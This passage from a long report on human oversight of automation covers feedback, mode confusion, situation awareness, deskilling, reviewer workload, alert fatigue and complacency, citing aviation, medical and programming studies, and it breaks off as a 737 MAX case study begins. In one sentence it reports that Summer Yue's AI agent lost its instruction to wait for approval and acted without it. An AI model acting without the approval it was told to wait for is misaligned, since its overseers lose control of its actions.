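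Norman also quotes a 1987 incident report from the captain of a three-engined airliner. The second officer noticed that one fuel tank was emptying although he was feeding all the engines from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window, and he saw fuel streaming from it. Meanwhile the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll, because the autopilot had been holding it level against the uneven weight.

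The autopilot had been turning the wheel in plain view of all three crew members. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer again failed to notice the wheel's position, even though he had read the incident report.

Norman concludes that the main problem is poor feedback rather than too much automation. A first officer flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have started asking why. Designers leave such remarks out of automatic equipment because it works without them. Norman thought it would be easy to write a program that reported one known kind of excessive correction. But in 1989 nobody knew how to build one that recognised unforeseen anomalies and reported them without becoming a nuisance.

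Human colleagues don't always supply this feedback either. On a 1979 commuter flight, another of Norman's cases, the captain became incapacitated during the approach and stopped answering the first officer. He seldom answered anyway, so his silence gave no warning, and the aircraft crashed. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

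### Mode confusion

The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots lose track of what their flight automation is set to do. In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Endsley, an engineer who has studied operators' awareness, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The pilots may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same control set both, and its display showed "33" for the rate and "3.3" for the angle. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

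If only the pilot can change the mode, the pilot can in principle keep track of it by remembering the last command. But modern automation also changes modes by itself. Barshi (2024) gives the example of "altitude capture", in which an aircraft moves from climbing to level flight as it reaches its assigned altitude. Airlines put great effort into teaching pilots these sequences, but Barshi admits that pilots still don't always supervise the automation successfully.

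Sarter and Woods argued that automatic mode changes also change the kind of mistake people make. A pilot may fail to intervene because nothing seems to need it, rather than give a wrong command. Sarter and colleagues call the result an automation surprise, which *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes as a point where the system behaves differently than the operator expects. Summer Yue had one when her agent lost the instruction to wait for approval. Pilots of the 737 MAX had no display showing when an automatic function called MCAS was pushing the nose down.

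One remedy is to make mode changes obvious and the system's behaviour predictable, as Endsley recommends in *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016). A mode label helps a supervisor only if they know what the system will do in that mode.

### How automation changes situation awareness

Even with a good display, a supervisor can lose track of what is happening. Researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. *Nothing can go wrong* (2021) defines situation awareness as knowledge relevant to the task. Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot might see a thunderstorm on the radar, understand that it means turbulence, and work out that the aircraft will reach it in four minutes.

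Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested how automation affects this knowledge. Participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. There were five conditions:

1. The participant worked without help.
2. The system gave advice, and the participant decided.
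3. The system acted if the participant consented.
4. The system acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The system did everything.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make decisions unaided. Those who had been using automation took longer, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They still perceived the basic facts but were less able to understand what those facts meant. This loss of awareness was greatest under full automation and smaller when participants had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

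The third and fourth conditions resemble the rights of approval and interruption. Holding either right kept people more involved than full automation did, but it did not give them the understanding that comes from doing the task. A supervisor who has only ever approved routes may need extra time to choose one when the system fails.

Later results make it harder to recommend simply giving people more to do. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation. In some trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each. In others, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the students about its state. Students processed the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and missed the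 most when they did everything by hand.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to report the same experiment more fully, found higher awareness and lower workload when the computer also selected the option, possibly because choosing takes attention that people could otherwise use to follow the situation. But when the automation failed, students recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them.

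Leaving one important decision to the human may be a reasonable compromise between full automation and manual control. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, 12 professional pilots performed tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks at the same time. When the computer found the target but the pilot released the weapon, pilots responded faster on the monitoring task than when the computer did all the targeting. They also tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand.

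These experiments used simplified tasks and few participants, so they are weak evidence of how much awareness an experienced operator would lose. Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial process control and wrote that human factors models had been little use in predicting performance there. The loss of awareness may be smaller, or take a different form, among professionals who know their plant well.

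Supervisors can overestimate how well they understand what a system is doing. Macquarie University's *Vehicle automation can leave drivers "out of the loop" and at risk* describes an experiment in which people using automated driving systems overestimated their situation awareness and readiness to respond, and were slower to recognise hazards than people who were driving themselves. To check its supervisors' understanding, an organisation should therefore stop a simulation and ask them specific questions, as Kaber and Endsley did.

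### More data, better explanations and transparency

Adding data doesn't necessarily improve observability. Knight's 97 emails contained the clue its staff needed, and the airliner's control wheel showed that the autopilot was compensating, but the information didn't stand out in either case. Some old nuclear control rooms had a better display by accident. Mechanical counters showed the position of a device that was usually under automatic control, and they clicked when it moved, so operators could hear the automation working while looking at something else.

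An explanation also differs from a view of the system's state. Suppose a lending system refuses an applicant and gives her low income as the reason. That explanation can be clear and faithful to the system's calculation even if the system read the income from someone else's file. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to see which file the system used. Conversely, a thermometer reading that shows a machine is overheating is enough to justify stopping it, even without an explanation of the cause.

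Designers use "transparency" for displays that show some mix of a system's activities, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 experiments on such displays. Nine measured situation awareness and found either an improvement or no effect. In one experiment, people monitoring a robotic squad member understood and predicted its situation better when the display included hazards, constraints and uncertainties. In another, nuclear control room operators reported better awareness when they received spoken and visual information about what the automation was doing. The operators rated their own awareness, so the experience of the overconfident drivers is a reason to give that result less weight.

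Overall, the review found that extra information about the system had a promising effect on people's awareness and performance, without adding to their mental workload, when they responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display. The review compares experiments without pooling them, so it gives no general figure for how many more faults people would detect or how much faster they would respond.

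One experiment contradicts the finding on workload. Transparent displays increased workload and made people worse at handling several tasks at once, while opaque displays were associated with better comprehension and prediction. Extra information takes time to read and may draw attention away from the task it is meant to support. A display that helps someone decide on a single proposal could therefore slow down someone watching a dozen systems. Before adopting a transparent display, an organisation should measure detection, workload and response time together, with supervisors handling as many tasks as they do in practice.

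### Evidence from outside the system

The airliner's second officer confirmed the fuel leak by looking out a window. That view of the wing was useful because it did not depend on the fuel gauges or the autopilot. If a supervisor sees only what the system reports, an error in the system can also remove the evidence of that error.

*On Your Watch* uses the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* to show how automation can delay the detection of errors. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the position from the ship's heading and speed, without allowing for wind and current, and marked the change with small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates. The officers regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took it from the same receiver, which also supplied the radar map.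 The ship ran aground near Nantucket about 34 hours after leaving port, some 17 miles off course. A second navigation receiver on the bridge, using different radio signals, could have revealed the error, but the officers did not compare the two.

The benefit of a second source depends on how often it misses the same faults as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

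Suppose each of two sources misses 20 faults in 100. If their errors are independent, only 4 faults get past both. If both take their readings from the same broken receiver, 20 still get past, and the sources' agreement may make the supervisor more confident than a single source would.

A warning system's silence is weak evidence that all is well, because a broken one is silent too. Kaber and Endsley describe the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit, whose crew had not set the flaps and slats properly for take-off. The crew relied on the warning system to alert them, but it had failed. All but one of the people on board died. The crew would have found the error if they had looked at the flap setting.

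A system's estimate of its own reliability has the same weakness. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends showing operators confidence scores but warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities. A low score is a good reason to look closer, but a high score doesn't make the check unnecessary, because the system may have misread its input. To check an AI agent's work independently, an operator would open the mailbox or bank account it was working on rather than rely on its log.

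Supervisors' judgement can also become less independent. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Asking radiologists to record an opinion before they see the suggestion would preserve a separate judgement, but would require a full reading each time.

Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If two sources each give a false warning in 5 per cent of harmless cases, independently of each other, a supervisor who responds to either will act on a false warning in nearly 10 per cent of those cases. Waiting until both give a warning would cut this to 0.25 per cent, but the supervisor would miss every fault that only one source detects. When the sources disagree, the supervisor needs enough skill to judge which is right.

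## Keeping the skill to judge and to take over

Supervisors can lose the skill to judge a system, or to do its work themselves, because the system leaves them little chance to practise. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this problem is built into automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator of an automated plant therefore gets little practice on ordinary days, but has to take control when something has gone wrong and running the process takes more skill than usual.

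Experienced plant operators change a process with a few well-timed actions, while novices overshoot and have to keep correcting. An operator who has only monitored for years may go back to working like a novice. When the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell a fault in the plant from a badly judged correction. Knowledge also fades without use, and Bainbridge thought that classroom teaching without practice would do little to preserve it. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

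### Veto skill and takeover skill

A person needs veto skill to recognise and reject a system's bad action, and takeover skill to do the task in the system's place. An editor who reads Spanish may spot a mistranslated clause in a contract without being able to translate the contract. Veto skill is enough here because the editor only has to reject the translation. But disconnecting an autopilot also requires takeover skill, because someone then has to fly the aircraft.

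Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if a computer took hours to find them. In other cases checking is almost as hard as doing the work. To tell whether a chemical batch is heating too fast, an operator has to know what its temperature should be at each stage, and Bainbridge thinks this takes special training or a special display.

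She also pointed out that if a firm uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, a supervisor, even with practice, has no sound basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to accept.

### What airline pilots retained

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off, the latter being a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make.

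The pilots' hand-eye skills were still mostly intact. While arriving at the airport, they strayed from an assigned altitude 5 times out of 48 when flying by hand from basic instruments, and once out of 48 on autopilot. Casner and colleagues found no significant effect of automation on performance in this phase. Partial automation caused more trouble when pilots climbed away from an abandoned landing. They missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand and left the thrust to the automation, and twice out of 32 when they controlled both.

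The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they flew without the computer that normally manages the route, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing with no significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. All but one could still tune the radio navigation equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were or decide what had to happen next.

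The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument failures, with the automatic failure warnings secretly disabled. Across all 48 failures, pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 cases and diagnosed the problem in 37. But they kept to the assigned altitude and heading and avoided a stall warning in only 15. In at least 22 cases, then, a pilot diagnosed the problem correctly but did so too late or did not respond well enough. One failure was especially hard because it made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong.

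A 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues similarly found that after four months without flying, newly trained pilots kept their hand-eye skills but had lost much of their ability to recall procedures, track their position and recognise abnormal situations. Supervisors need that kind of thinking to veto as well as to take over, so an organisation can't assume that supervisors who only approve or refuse will keep the skill to do so.

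The 2014 study tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). These pilots may have lost skill by not following what the automation was doing, or weaker navigators may be more easily distracted.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

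*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' performance before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could look separately at examinations done without it.

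Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this 6-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Other changes may explain some of the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, so they can't rule out that doctors were hurrying. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding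 that AI alone had reduced doctors' skills.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI switched on, which is still below the rate before the clinics had AI. A change in patients or working pace could have lowered both later figures, but so could a large loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

Even if exposure to AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been concentrating less on days without it, rather than losing the ability to spot adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that reliance on AI makes clinicians less motivated and less focused. If so, more practice might do little to help.

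*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre where half of the examination rooms had AI, and found no evidence of deskilling. It was also observational, and it excluded examinations by novices. The two studies do not settle whether routine AI use makes experienced doctors worse at detecting adenomas without it.

### Programmers who learned with AI

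Newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme produced the trial, says the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, not the 17 that Anthropic's figures imply. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

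The quiz measured veto skill better than takeover skill. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which Shen and Tamkin consider important for overseeing code written by AI. It did not test writing code. The gap was largest on debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them unaided, which probably taught them how to find faults.

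Results also varied with how people used the AI. Seven participants who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, while four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more able or curious may have asked better questions.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial doesn't show that people become slower. It measured knowledge of one library immediately after about half an hour's work, so it can't show what the same programmers would know after a year. The assistant was also a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which need less input from the user, but they didn't test this.

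A later experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. Long-term evidence is scarce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the datasets with millions of records of AI use contain no learning outcomes, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

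### Practice as a remedy

**Scheduled manual work** keeps up a skill by using it on the real task. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. The practice has to exercise the skill the person would need. Eleven of the 16 airline pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep up the skill of reading the instruments.

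Manual work can also mean worse results while people practise. In the Polish clinics' second period, doctors detected adenomas about 3 percentage points less often on days without AI than on days with it. If the fall in unaided detection was a real loss of skill, doing 47 per cent of that period's examinations without AI did not prevent it.

**Simulator sessions** let people rehearse failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the real system. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

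Rehearsing particular failures may not be enough. Seven of the airline pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three instrument failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest this training may cover only a few familiar faults. Training can also leave out a fault that pilots later face, as happened with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

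**Recency requirements** make people prove recent practice before they can work. Under the rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots lose the right to fly on instruments after six months without flying. The 1971 experiment found a significant loss of cognitive skill sooner, after four months.

A rule that counts hours at work can also fail to measure the skill in question. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, but none reported even occasional practice at navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. A better rule would name the skill and test it without assistance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in the skill they have acquired. A supervisor's good results with a system are therefore weak evidence of what they could do without it.

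**Rotation** moves people between supervising the system and doing the work. It can give newcomers the experience that earlier operators got from manual jobs, if they do the manual work long enough to meet difficult cases. The doctors in Poland switched between days with and without AI, which was a rough form of rotation. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who used AI every day, so it can't show whether rotation slowed any loss of skill.

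Supervisors can also practise while the automation is running. A pilot might work out when the aircraft should start its descent and compare the answer with the computer's. Casner and colleagues recommend studying this kind of active monitoring, but they doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

All these remedies cost money, and the expense is hardest to justify when the automation works well. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

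### When a skill can be given up

Some skills may not be worth the effort of maintaining them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill level. Patients at a clinic that nearly always has working AI may be better off even if its doctors become worse at working without it.

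How often the AI must be available for patients to gain overall depends on how much it helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If detection is 8.1 points above the original rate with AI and, because of lost skill, 6 points below it without AI, patients gain overall when the AI runs in more than 43 per cent of examinations. But the unaided doctors in those trials may already have lost skill through using AI. If their rate had fallen by 6 points, aided detection would be only 2.1 points above the original rate, and the AI would have to run in more than 74 per cent of examinations.

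These averages don't show what happens when the system fails and someone has to take over. An organisation can safely let its staff lose the skill to take over if vetoing an action leaves things safe and nobody has to finish the job by hand. For example, a clerk who rejects a suspicious payment can leave it unpaid while someone investigates, but the clerk still needs the skill to recognise a suspicious payment.

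If a veto isn't enough, there has to be a safe fallback, such as an automatic shutdown, an independent backup system or another trained person who can arrive in time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. People can shut a process down manually if they have several minutes to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

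A veto that is enough to stop one action may not be enough during a long outage. A single payment can wait a day, but if the payment system is down for a month, someone has to pay the bills by hand.

Giving up the task can also make the veto less effective. The programmers who worked without AI seem to have learned to find faults by making errors and fixing them. If a firm stops training people to write code, it may eventually have few employees who can tell when the code is wrong.

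## Spare capacity: too much work and too little

A supervisor who can tell when the code is wrong still needs time and attention to read it. Other duties, such as reviewing more requests or answering messages, leave less of both. Having very little to do is also a problem, because people tend to stop watching closely when a system almost never fails.

### How waiting time grows with workload

Utilisation is the share of a supervisor's time that the work takes up. If requests arrive at an average rate λ and each takes an average time s to review, utilisation is:

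ρ = λs

With 60 requests an hour and 40 seconds per review, the supervisor is busy for 2,400 of every 3,600 seconds, so ρ is about 0.67. That seems to leave plenty of slack. But requests don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait while the supervisor finishes earlier ones. In a simple model of a queue with one reviewer, the mean time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is:

W = s/(1 − ρ)

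This gives 2 minutes at 60 requests an hour and 6 minutes at 80, so a third more requests triples the time. At 90 an hour, ρ reaches 1 and the queue grows without limit.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to a decision | Share taking over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 1 minute | 1% |
| 60 | 67% | 2 minutes | 8% |
| 80 | 89% | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 85 | 94% | 12 minutes | 66% |

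The last column shows how often the decision comes too late when the supervisor has only a right of interruption and the harm takes 5 minutes. The supervisor is free when a new request arrives one time in three at 60 requests an hour, but only one time in nine at 80.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one person handles them in order, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the mean at 80 requests an hour would be 3 minutes 20 seconds instead of 6 minutes. If requests came in bursts, the mean would be longer. Letting urgent requests jump the queue helps only if someone can recognise them before the review.

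Supervisors under pressure tend to shorten each review rather than let the queue grow. To keep the mean at 2 minutes, they would have to cut the average review from 40 seconds to 33 at 80 requests an hour, and to 24 at 120. AI agents can easily generate requests at these rates. Suppose supervisors miss 10 per cent of harmful requests with 40-second reviews, and that the share doubles for every 10 seconds they cut. They would then miss about 17 per cent at 80 requests an hour and 30 per cent at 120. A firm that tracked only waiting times would see no change, even though its supervisors were missing three times the share of harmful requests.

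### How many systems one person can supervise

Research on people who control several robots deals with a similar limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is roughly how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to give it new instructions. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once. A common formula is:

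fan-out = 1 + neglect time/interaction time

If a warehouse robot works for 4 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time, the fan-out is 5. An operator with five such robots is always busy and has no time to spare for unexpected problems. With three robots, the operator is busy 60 per cent of the time. An organisation that relies on the operator to catch such problems should therefore assign each operator considerably fewer robots than the calculated fan-out.

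The formula also makes the job look easier than it is. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that it ignores false alarms and assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence. If the operator needs an extra 30 seconds to recall what each robot was doing, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3.7. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, use neglect times to predict how a team of robots will perform, but only under certain assumptions of independence. A lost radio link could break such an assumption by leaving several robots needing help at once.

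Neglect time is also hard to measure, because it depends partly on how long the operator believes the robot can work acceptably without attention. A robot that is doing the wrong thing with no sign of trouble may seem to need none.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

Operators of chemical plants and power stations can receive more alarms than they can handle. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published guidelines on this in 1999. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, EEMUA's goal was less than one alarm every ten minutes, and it considered two manageable and five probably too demanding. For the first ten minutes after a plant upset, it considered fewer than ten alarms manageable and more than 20 hard to cope with.

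These limits fit a simple calculation of how much of an operator's time alarms take up. If each alarm takes two minutes to deal with, one every ten minutes takes up 20 per cent of the operator's time, two take up 40 per cent and five take up all of it. But the limits are closer to informed rules of thumb than to measurements of what people can do. Emerson, which sells control systems, says that targets in the EEMUA guide and two later standards come largely from the practical experience of the companies that helped write them.

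The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from industry:

| | Average alarms per day | Peak alarms per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |
| Other | 900 | 180 |

The power industry's average works out at about 14 alarms every ten minutes. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood", a rate too high for the operator to manage effectively. But Chemical Processing also cites a study of 37 operator consoles that averaged only 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation.

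Average alarm rates do not show when operators most need spare capacity. One fault can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread, so alarms arrive in bursts while the operator is also trying to work out what is wrong. Pilots of the 737 MAX similarly faced several alerts at once. Plants can reduce the burden by removing alarms that call for no action, but the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warns that factors other than the number of alarms matter. Deleting useful alarms to meet a target reduces operators' workload but leaves them less well informed.

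### Drug alerts and what override rates hide

Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians about risky prescriptions, such as combinations of drugs that interact badly. Here, "overriding" an alert means prescribing despite the warning. An override is justified if the warning didn't matter for that patient. An unjustified override is a miss, because the clinician has let a harmful or needlessly risky prescription through.

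Clinicians override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. For drug-interaction alerts, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and put the rate at 90 per cent. A preprint, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), estimated 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The rates vary too much for either average to be a good prediction for a particular hospital.

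A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are missing important warnings. Suppose ten alerts in 100 matter. A doctor who heeds exactly those ten and a doctor who heeds ten at random both override 90 per cent of alerts. The first doctor misses no important alerts, while the second misses nine of the ten on average.

Someone has to check patients' records to tell whether an override was justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and clinicians judged 29.4 to 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts, the range was 0 to 95 per cent. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2 per cent of 496 overrides appropriate, even though they came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices.

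Unjustified overrides seem more dangerous than justified ones. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive-care study that found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 unjustified overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 justified ones. This is an association, and the judgements depended on what the patients' charts recorded.

Sometimes a single rule causes much of the workload. At a large teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. One combination of blood thinners accounted for 49.8 per cent of the alerts. Pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests that most needed no correction. A more precise rule for that combination could remove many alerts without weakening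 the other rules.

Researchers often report how many alerts clinicians override but don't check which overrides were justified. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. The paper recommends measuring alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

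### Overload and habituation

A supervisor may miss an important alert because too many have arrived at once, or because of habituation, which is declining attention to a signal that has repeatedly proved unimportant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding automatic, which leads clinicians to overlook real ones. A quiet period lets an overloaded supervisor catch up, but it doesn't reverse habituation.

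Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from habituation using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

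The number of patients or visits a year had no detectable effect. But those totals are a crude measure of pressure, since a part-time clinician can be rushed in every session.

Ancker and colleagues also tracked acceptance of six new reminders and found no steady decline, which counts against habituation. But they cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. They treat repeated reminders as a cause of overload, although a clinician who has already dismissed a warning about the same patient could also be habituated to it. Reducing repeats makes sense under either explanation.

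### Too little to do

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement.

Supervising automation may have a similar effect. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* found that brain activity associated with monitoring weakened the longer people supervised a simulated automated system. The study describes this change only as a potential sign that someone can no longer monitor properly, and missed faults would be stronger evidence.

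Reliable automation can also make people complacent: they check it too little because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with monitoring for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

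They distinguish complacency from automation bias, in which people rely on an imperfect decision aid and make errors, either by failing to act when it gives no warning or by following its wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias in the studies they reviewed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters are a later example of people putting in less effort when automation is more reliable. The recruiters judged applications less accurately when they had the better AI.

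Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, as Aghion and Tirole's model shows, but the supervisor may then not notice if the system becomes less reliable. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well automation performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, because participants in the paper's experiment had only one task.

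### Why a lighter workload isn't enough

Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that removing competing tasks should reduce complacency. But someone with nothing to do except watch is still subject to the vigilance decrement, and may turn their attention to something else. Uber's operator in Tempe had only to supervise the car, and she was streaming a video. The queueing formula cannot represent this failure because it assumes that a supervisor notices each fault as soon as it arrives. A supervisor who handles one fault a year has almost zero utilisation, but may still miss that fault.

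*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* points out that automation usually reduces workload, yet monitoring often gets worse. Operators don't automatically give their spare attention to the system, because looking at it rarely reveals anything useful. The paper describes handing control back to the operator from time to time as one way to prevent complacency. Operators then have to follow the process closely enough to run it, and may notice changes they would have missed while watching. These manual periods take time, so an organisation should schedule them when operators have spare capacity.

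## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override procedure crews could not use in time

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots had a procedure for stopping it. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had used that procedure on the same aircraft and landed safely.

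### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. To improve handling, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

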